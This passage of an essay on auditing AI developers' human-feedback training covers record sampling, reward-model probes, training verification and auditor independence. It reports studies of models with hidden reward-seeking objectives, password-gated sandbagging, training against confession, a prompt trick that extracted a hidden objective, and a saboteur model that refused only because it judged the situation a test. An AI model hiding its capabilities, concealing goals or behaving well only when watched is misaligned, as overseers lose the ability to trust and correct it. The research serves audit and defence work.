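Sampling each category of records separately helps if the errors are concentrated in one category. Suppose 1,200 of the comparisons concern health and half of those are wrong. Those 600 errors are only 0.25% of all the comparisons, so a general sample of 299 would miss them almost half the time. Five records drawn from the health comparisons alone would include at least one error with 97% probability. But the auditor has to think of health as a category first, and is unlikely to have a category for records that contain a saboteur's trigger phrase.

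Convenient samples also detect less than their size suggests. If one rater in 100 is careless and the developer supplies 299 records from just ten raters, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the careless rater's work. The formula is also valid only if the auditor recognises every fault on sight. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 records rather than 299.

### What the preference data rewards

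Each record can look reasonable while the whole set leans in a direction nobody intended. Researchers have built tools that describe such leanings in plain words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic popularized, by starting from the choices and working back to principles that could explain them.

In their procedure, an AI model looks at pairs of answers with the winner marked and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The AI model then decides which answer in each pair each remaining principle favors, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair. Finally, the software discards principles that don't help predict the choices or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest.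 To test the resulting list, the researchers give it to an AI judge and count how often the judge reproduces the original choices.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and often recovered rules close to the originals. In a harder test, they reversed every choice in a set of real human comparisons. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without the inferred principles, but 66% with them. In a larger run, the figures were 34% and 61%. This is encouraging for auditors, who need a tool that can detect preferences the AI judge doesn't share. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the choice of judge matters.

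A list of principles also leaves some judgments open. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity, the list doesn't determine whether a long correct answer beats a short one with a small mistake. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists in two ways, with an AI judge that read the whole list and with a majority vote among the principles. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time. Different AI models applying the same principle also agreed 73% of the time about which answer it favoured, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time.

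Rewriting unclear principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but the AI judge's success at reproducing people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the choices it failed to reproduce reflect noise that no list of principles could explain, but an auditor who presents ten principles as "what the data rewards" still overstates what they show. The principles are better used as leads for further investigation, and the report should name the model that applied them.

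The tool by Movva and colleagues compares answers numerically rather than asking an AI model to guess at reasons. It converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network to break these differences into 32 recurring features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. An AI model then names each feature, and a regression estimates how much it changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Predictions based on the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The tool wasn't given the reasons that some raters had written down, but 60% of these matched an active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

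In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism were 12 percentage points more likely to win. An auditor who found this in a company's data would want to check whether the company told its raters to prefer such answers, and whether it promised candour in its behaviour specification. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so an auditor would need other methods for those.

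### What the reward model rewards

An auditor with access to the reward model can run an experiment instead of looking for correlations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes the basic method. An AI model rewrites an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length and everything else about the same. The reward model scores both versions. People then judge 100 pairs for each feature, because the reward model's preference for a feature is a fault only if people don't share it.

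Suppose the reward model scores the more flattering version higher in 80 of 100 pairs, and people prefer it in 45. That 35-point gap is a concrete finding that the developer can dispute or fix. The auditor should compare two rewritten versions rather than an original and a rewrite, because rewriting may also raise the score by tidying the grammar.

This works only for features that somebody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for others. It takes 50 pairs of answers and generates possible reasons for the reward model's preference in each. It keeps a reason only if people preferred the other answer and editing the answers in both directions changes the scores as the reason predicts. The second condition is important because an AI model can always come up with a plausible explanation for why one answer scored higher.

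The RewardBench 2 experiments showed that a reward model can score well yet hardly improve the chatbot trained on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that common benchmarks can't rule this out. It constructs four cases with identical reward models and identical test data, so every benchmark of the usual kind gives the same result in all four. The cases differ only in the model at the start of training, but the effect on the outcome is positive in some and negative in others. An auditor therefore needs the starting model too. An inexpensive check is to have that model write many answers to each prompt, let the reward model pick the best, and ask people whether the picks are good.

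### Tying the disclosure to the training run

All these checks assume that the developer has handed over the data and the reward model it really used. Three technical methods could help an auditor confirm this, though some require far more resources than others.

The methods for checking a disclosure all begin before training, when the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the data, the code and the starting weights and deposits it with the auditor. Changing even one comparison in the data afterwards would change the hash. The auditor can therefore confirm later what the files contained on that date, but the developer could still have trained on something else.

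In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method called proof of training data to close that gap. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training. The auditor picks some intervals at random, reruns the training for each one from its starting version with the disclosed data and settings, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. A false claim about the weight on users' votes would affect every interval, so rerunning even one or two might expose it. A few planted comparisons would affect only the intervals that used them, so the auditor could miss them, as with record sampling.

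Rerunning 1% of a training stage takes about 1% of the stage's computing power. Storage is a bigger problem. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up roughly a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand saved versions take up about a petabyte. Chips also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor has to accept near matches, and a careful cheater could exploit that tolerance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, so the developer would also have to keep those answers and their scores.

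Zero-knowledge proofs don't require an auditor to trust near matches. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. But they are extremely slow for training. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A 500-billion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion, each step would take well over a year. Faster methods have probably appeared since, but proving the training of a model that large is still far from practical.

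Proving that a finished model gave a particular output is much easier. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a developer could prove its reward model's scores on 300 matched pairs in about six days on one machine. Auditors could then test a reward model they had never seen and confirm that the scores came from the model whose fingerprint they held.

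Secure enclaves are the fastest option. These are protected areas of a chip that run a program and sign a statement of which code and data they used. Tests on Nvidia's H100 in 2024 found a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on a single chip, though training uses thousands of chips and moves far more data between them. The signature can be trusted only if the hardware is secure, and the developer usually has physical control of it. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

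Even a perfect proof would show only that the chatbot was trained on a particular set of files. The proof would still succeed if bots had filled in all 240,000 comparisons, so someone would have to sample the records to check whether people made them.

### Auditing games

It is hard to know how good auditors are at finding hidden problems, because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real chatbot. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw and another looks for it.

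The game most relevant to human feedback used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Its training documents described many such errors, but the researchers rewarded it for exploiting only some of them and trained it not to admit doing so when asked. The model then also exploited errors from the documents that it had not been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, which was the hidden objective the auditors had to find.

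Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had the weights and the training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The successful teams used tools that identify concepts active inside the model, searched the training data for odd documents, and tried prompts that got around the model's training against revealing the objective. One such prompt has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned not to reveal its objective as an assistant may still do so when writing as someone else. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from four teams and one model. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the successful teams had both.

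Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

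In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two cheats and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored both cheats to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

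The planted models may be harder to catch than any that arise by accident, because experts designed them to fool other experts. The game is therefore a fair test of how well an audit would work on a dishonest developer, but a harsh test of how well it would work on an honest one. For audits of honest developers, the practical lesson is that an auditor who wants to know what a model can do should retrain it briefly before testing, and doesn't need to determine whether it was hiding anything.

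### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can play it hundreds of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic agent that played the game by Marks and colleagues. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were crucial to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

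In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on many more targets. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with its best tool, which had a second AI model generate many fragments of raw text for the target to continue.

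These rates make the agent look more accurate than it was, because it could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate the other nine. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the agent averaged 51% on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It averaged 22% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and then had more thorough training against confessing. The lower figure may be the better guide, because ordinary human feedback is more like sample conversations than documents about the model. But a preference spread across 240,000 comparisons could be even harder to find than a behaviour planted on purpose.

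Tools that examined the models' internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools, but this is weaker evidence against white-box access than it seems. Several of the prompting tools depend on controls that public chatbots often lack, such as choosing the first words of the model's answer. The agent also used many tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could request raw text completions, it never did. And the benchmark didn't test access to training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. That access matters most for auditing human feedback, where the evidence is mostly in the records.

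Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had marked incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were obscured by thousands of mildly odd transcripts. Auditors should therefore read the worst transcripts as well as the average scores, and developers should give them access to both.

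### When the model recognises a test

Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can tell when someone is evaluating them and may behave differently as a result. This makes it less safe to assume that black-box audits show how a system would behave in practice, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts as one of their strengths. The assumption was reasonable in 2024.

In one test scenario, an employee pressed one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the situation was real, and noted that refusing would look compliant in a test and might win it more freedom later. It then refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have concluded that it had behaved exactly as it should.

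Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and never flatters in those. An auditor would measure a flattery rate of 2%. Running ten times as many tests would make the auditor more confident in that figure without correcting it.

One way around this problem is to use real conversations. Treutlein and colleagues checked their saboteurs partly by taking transcripts of real use, removing one of the model's turns and having the model write it again. An auditor could do the same with a sample of users' chats, if their privacy were suitably protected, or simply count how often the released chatbot gave way to mistaken users in the last month. Both methods need records that only the developer has.

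Reading the model's reasoning also helps, as it did with the saboteur. But public services often hide the raw reasoning, and Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's monitoring scores without it. They recommend that evaluators working inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind repeat their comparison of the three companies.

### Are there claims worth auditing?

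Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover the important questions, and there are no settled methods for answering them. In Cotra's view, outsiders need more evidence above all, so investigators should come up with hypotheses about risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

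The objection applies to a lot of what developers publish about human feedback. An auditor can't check the claim that "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", because no record could show it to be false. But human feedback is easier to audit than loss of control. Anthropic's 8% figure for exposed reasoning and OpenAI's 72.6% for agreement between raters are precise enough that someone with the right logs could disprove either in a few days if it were false. Such claims are rare mainly because nobody requires them, and a disclosure standard could change that without a breakthrough in measurement.

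Cotra is right about a different danger, that auditors will check what is easy to check. A company could have every figure on its form confirmed while its chatbot fed users' delusions, if no item on the form covered them. Finding what the form is missing takes open-ended investigation. Verification can follow once somebody has turned the discovery into a question with a definite answer. Investigation and verification may be jobs for different people, since *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and suggests that the two need quite different skills.

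Cotra's case for publishing the evidence applies to both jobs, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a thorough auditor from a friendly one. METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. An auditor of preference data could publish the sample size, the sampling method, the agreement rates by topic and the instructions given to the new raters without identifying any raters or releasing any private chats.

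## Who would do the auditing, and what keeps them independent?

Auditors need the developer's cooperation to check feedback records or a reward model, and outside audits are voluntary in the United States until Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. For now, developers decide which auditors get access and on what terms.

| | Access so far | Who pays | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes with raw reasoning and internal documents | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement and on what the government keeps secret |
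| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Anything from ordinary queries to a desk in the developer's office | Donors, while developers supply free use of models | Their own conclusions, after the developer's redactions |
| Commercial firms, such as Accenture | Similar to an employee's | The developer | The developer may keep a right to approve early reports |
| Academics | Mostly what any customer gets | Universities and grants | Complete, for whatever they can find out |

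Staff from any of these organisations can also be embedded reviewers, who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's.

### Engagements in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Neither depends on developers for funding. But *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and no single institution should hold most of the power over AI oversight. Human feedback is another reason to be cautious about government auditors, because officials who read raters' instructions may want to rewrite them, as China's labelling rules show.

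METR has done the most varied work of the non-profits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. For a review of one Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October 2026, METR reported that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

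METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

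Accenture is the main commercial example. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

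Academics can publish what they like, but a developer may suspend their accounts if their tests look like attacks. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports similar protection for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. This would help someone who sends a chatbot thousands of prompts to measure how often it flatters users, but it wouldn't give them access to the preference data.

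Auditors get the best view by working inside a company, but this can make it harder for them to stay independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

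An embedded auditor who tests a chatbot from a staff account could see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Embedded auditors should therefore repeat their tests from an ordinary account.

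### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But the two companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026).

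The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026) summarises the rest of Reuters' account in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. The sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its work. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, findings and what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential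 details, and evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

These replies describe quite different powers. If a company can only redact a report, and the auditor can say so, readers at least know that something is missing, but if the company can withhold approval, they may never learn that the report existed. Anthropic's approval right would seem to cover Accenture, which is new to the role and which Anthropic also pays.

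The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. An evaluator holding reward weights and raters' instructions from four competing companies would be a much more attractive target.

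Evaluators often need the information that AI companies want to keep secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the weight a reward signal gives to users' votes might interest a competitor, and it might also be the best explanation of why a chatbot flatters people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as examples of what the company can't share publicly, and most of the items on a human feedback disclosure form are training information.

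That update, published two days after the Reuters report, said that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on its eleven weeks at the company, came out three weeks later and shows how such terms work in practice. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly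 what is missing, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Redacting information to keep it from competitors also harms safety. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. A company that hides how it fixed a flaw in its reward model also keeps its competitors from learning the fix.

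Editing can be harder to detect than redaction. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes the terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hacking incident. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, but had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified. Publishing the drafts from before and after the company's comments would let readers judge such changes. METR (2026) did something similar for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing the original review, an updated one, and an account of the differences.

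For human feedback, a workable rule might let a company withhold exact figures but require it to disclose the direction and effect of a change. An auditor could then report that the developer had increased the weight on users' votes before a release, and that the share of test conversations containing flattery had risen from 8% to 11%. This would give users the information they need while revealing little to competitors.

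### Building a profession

Audits differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the word "audited" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust. The right-hand column below applies them to the imaginary chatbot Wren, whose developer says it didn't train on users' votes.

| Level | Typical length | Information about training | Checking Wren's claim |
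|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's written statements | The auditor has the developer's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, some training data, staff interviews | A sampled log might show a reward based on votes |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine any concern | The auditor can look through every stage |
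| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | The auditor can look for a hidden training run |

The January 2026 paper considered AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. The two higher levels weren't yet feasible. The paper counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 in length and access, though it addressed a narrow question.

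An AAL-1 audit is therefore almost useless for checking human feedback, even if it is a good test of whether the finished model can help with a cyberattack. An auditor would need at least AAL-2 to sample comparisons, and at that level could do so only if the auditor, not the company, chose which "subsets of training data" to see.

The paper also recommends an accreditation programme with specialist endorsements, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". This body could withdraw accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. People do move in such a small field. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote calls for a stronger assessment system in California,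 and of its 18 contributors, one has since gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute called AVERI to promote outside audits. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI is also working on auditing standards. According to The Decoder, it had $7.5 million in January 2026, towards a target of $13 million for 14 staff. Some of that money came from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage describes these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but a body that sets the rules for auditing these companies would have to be careful about such gifts.

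Another proposal, which the non-profit Fathom promotes, is for governments to license independent verification organisations. These private bodies would set detailed requirements and check developers against them, and developers that passed would get some protection in lawsuits. They could set standards for reward models faster than a legislature would. But if developers choose their verifier, verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the legal protection makes an easy pass more valuable.

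If people harmed by a chatbot could sue an auditor who had negligently approved it, auditors would have a financial reason to look harder. But a non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay a large judgment, as Accenture could, and might not find affordable insurance. Heavy liability might therefore leave most of the work to big commercial firms, which are the ones that rely on fees from developers.

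### What happens when the client pays

Financial auditors have long belonged to a licensed profession and faced lawsuits, but the companies they audit still choose and pay them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the case as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. It was Andersen's Houston office and the partners who ran the account that depended on Enron. Similarly, Faculty might need Anthropic's money even though Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, hardly does.

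Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor $10 million on average (0.2 × $50 million). If a supervisor rechecks one audit in ten and always catches a lenient one, the penalty for a lenient audit would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss. After EY failed to notice that €1.9 billion was missing at the German payments company Wirecard, Germany's audit supervisor fined EY's German firm €500,000. It also barred the firm from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar entities for two years, which probably hurt the firm more than the fine did.

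Historical evidence suggests that who pays for an assessment matters even without outright corruption. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied credit ratings from the 1970s, when Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

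The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal. Because the experiment made all these changes together, it can't show how much each contributed, and a payment pool without the rechecks might do less.

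Other remedies have a weaker record:

- Rotation. US law has required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years since the reforms that followed Enron. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China corrected more of their clients' accounts in the last year before such a change and the first year after it. Replacing the whole firm is more disruptive. In Italy, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in a new firm's first three years than later on.
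- Limits on consulting. The same reforms banned auditors from selling many other services to their clients. Researchers disagree about how much those services had biased audits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.
- Inspection. The US audit supervisor, created in 2002, found that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. It picks riskier audits on purpose, so the overall rate is probably lower, but two decades of inspection have clearly not made auditors reliably thorough.
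- Disclosing conflicts. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who were paid to push people's estimates upwards gave more biased advice when they had to reveal the incentive, and listeners didn't discount it enough.

The Gujarat design would be hard to copy exactly. It had hundreds of factories and many auditors to match at random, whereas only a handful of companies build leading chatbots and few evaluators could audit them. Rechecking an audit would also mean showing a developer's secrets to a second team. But developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could choose the auditor and set the fee, so the auditor would not lose income by giving a developer a bad report.

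The ban on working at two companies at once would make auditors less independent if it applied to whole organisations and not just individuals. An auditor embedded for years would depend on one client, and METR couldn't have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic within the same few months. Auditors would also lose the chance to compare developers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* counts among the main benefits of outside auditing.

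METR refuses fees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every tie. In the polemical article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that free tokens are worth money and that METR's funding is not fully separate from Anthropic's investors. Gyges traces $10 million of it to a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's most practical objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

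None of this shows that METR has gone easy on anyone, and some of its findings suggest otherwise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Still, accountants have rules on independence because outsiders usually can't tell when an auditor has held back. A guaranteed term of access, which a developer couldn't cut short after a bad report, would answer Gyges's objection better than assurances of good character.

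### Who could examine feedback data?

An independent auditor also needs to know where to look. Wirecard's auditor, EY, failed for years to ask a Singapore bank directly about money that the company claimed to hold there. An auditor of human feedback could make a similar mistake by accepting a developer's summary of its raters without contacting the labelling firms.

The organisations with the deepest access have mostly used it to study subjects other than human feedback. METR's engagements covered dangerous capabilities, misbehaving agents, monitoring and the pace of research. Accenture's work for Anthropic includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. None of these engagements focused mainly on raters, preference data or a reward model. An alignment assessment could cover them, however, and Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during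 training.

Many of the people who know how to examine reward models, including those who built RewardBench 2, work at universities and non-profits. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors use subcontractors and consortia to fill gaps in their expertise. This would suit reward models well, since a lead auditor that already had secure access could bring in a specialist for a few weeks.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited". For human feedback, this would mean someone who has managed raters, a statistician to draw the samples, and an engineer who can rerun part of a reinforcement learning stage. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. The manager who rewrote the raters' instructions could probably explain in ten minutes a pattern that auditors would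 need weeks to find in 240,000 comparisons.

The staff time for a single audit looks manageable. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about 1,100 working hours. Rating a sample of 299 comparisons takes 25 hours at five minutes each, so a team with 1,100 hours could sample ten categories of data separately and have most of its time left for the reward model and the training logs.

Auditing every release would be harder. If six developers each made five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and each update took 1,100 hours to audit, the work would occupy about 18 people full time, or about half of METR's staff of roughly 35. Auditors could reduce this work by examining the whole process once a year and, for each update, checking only the data, instructions and reward weights that had changed. The developer would then need to keep an accurate changelog, and the auditor would need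 to test whether it was complete.

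## Does disclosure change what developers do?

A developer could pass an audit of every figure on its disclosure form and go on training its chatbot exactly as before. Disclosure affects conduct only if somebody uses the information. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 policies that make organisations publish specific facts, such as the chemicals a factory releases or how easily a car rolls over. Applied to AI, their account of how such policies succeed has four steps:

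1. The developer publishes accurate information about its training.
2. Someone who can act on it, such as a customer, an investor or a regulator, finds it and understands it.
3. That person or body responds, perhaps by buying a different chatbot or opening an investigation.
4. The developer notices the response, or expects it, and changes what it does.

Disclosure may change what developers do before anyone reads it, because developers can anticipate the response. A company that knows it will have to report a flaw might fix the flaw first.

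An example with invented numbers shows how one weak step can keep disclosure from changing what a developer does. Suppose a developer must report a flaw in its next model. There is a 50% chance that a regulator or large customer will understand the report, and a 20% chance that one who understands it will respond in a way that costs the developer $100 million. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $10 million. If fixing the flaw would cost $30 million, the developer saves money by reporting it and releasing the model anyway. If the report were clear enough for everyone to understand, the expected cost would still be only $20 million. But if a regulator could block the release, and this raised the chance of a costly response to 80%, the expected cost would be $40 million even with the original report, and fixing the flaw would be cheaper.

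### Restaurants, water and heart surgery

The best-known example of successful disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that diners began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles and the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades had cut admissions by 20%.

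The apparent fall in hospital admissions did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) gathered more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions there would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores did rise, but this is weaker evidence that restaurants improved, because inspectors may have become more generous to those just below an A.

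A study of drinking water gives better support. From 1998, US water companies had to report their violations of safety standards to customers each year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations at the larger companies by 30% to 44%. Few of those customers could have switched to another supplier, so managers were presumably responding to complaints or the prospect of them. AI developers might respond the same way, even if few users would stop using a chatbot because of how it was trained.

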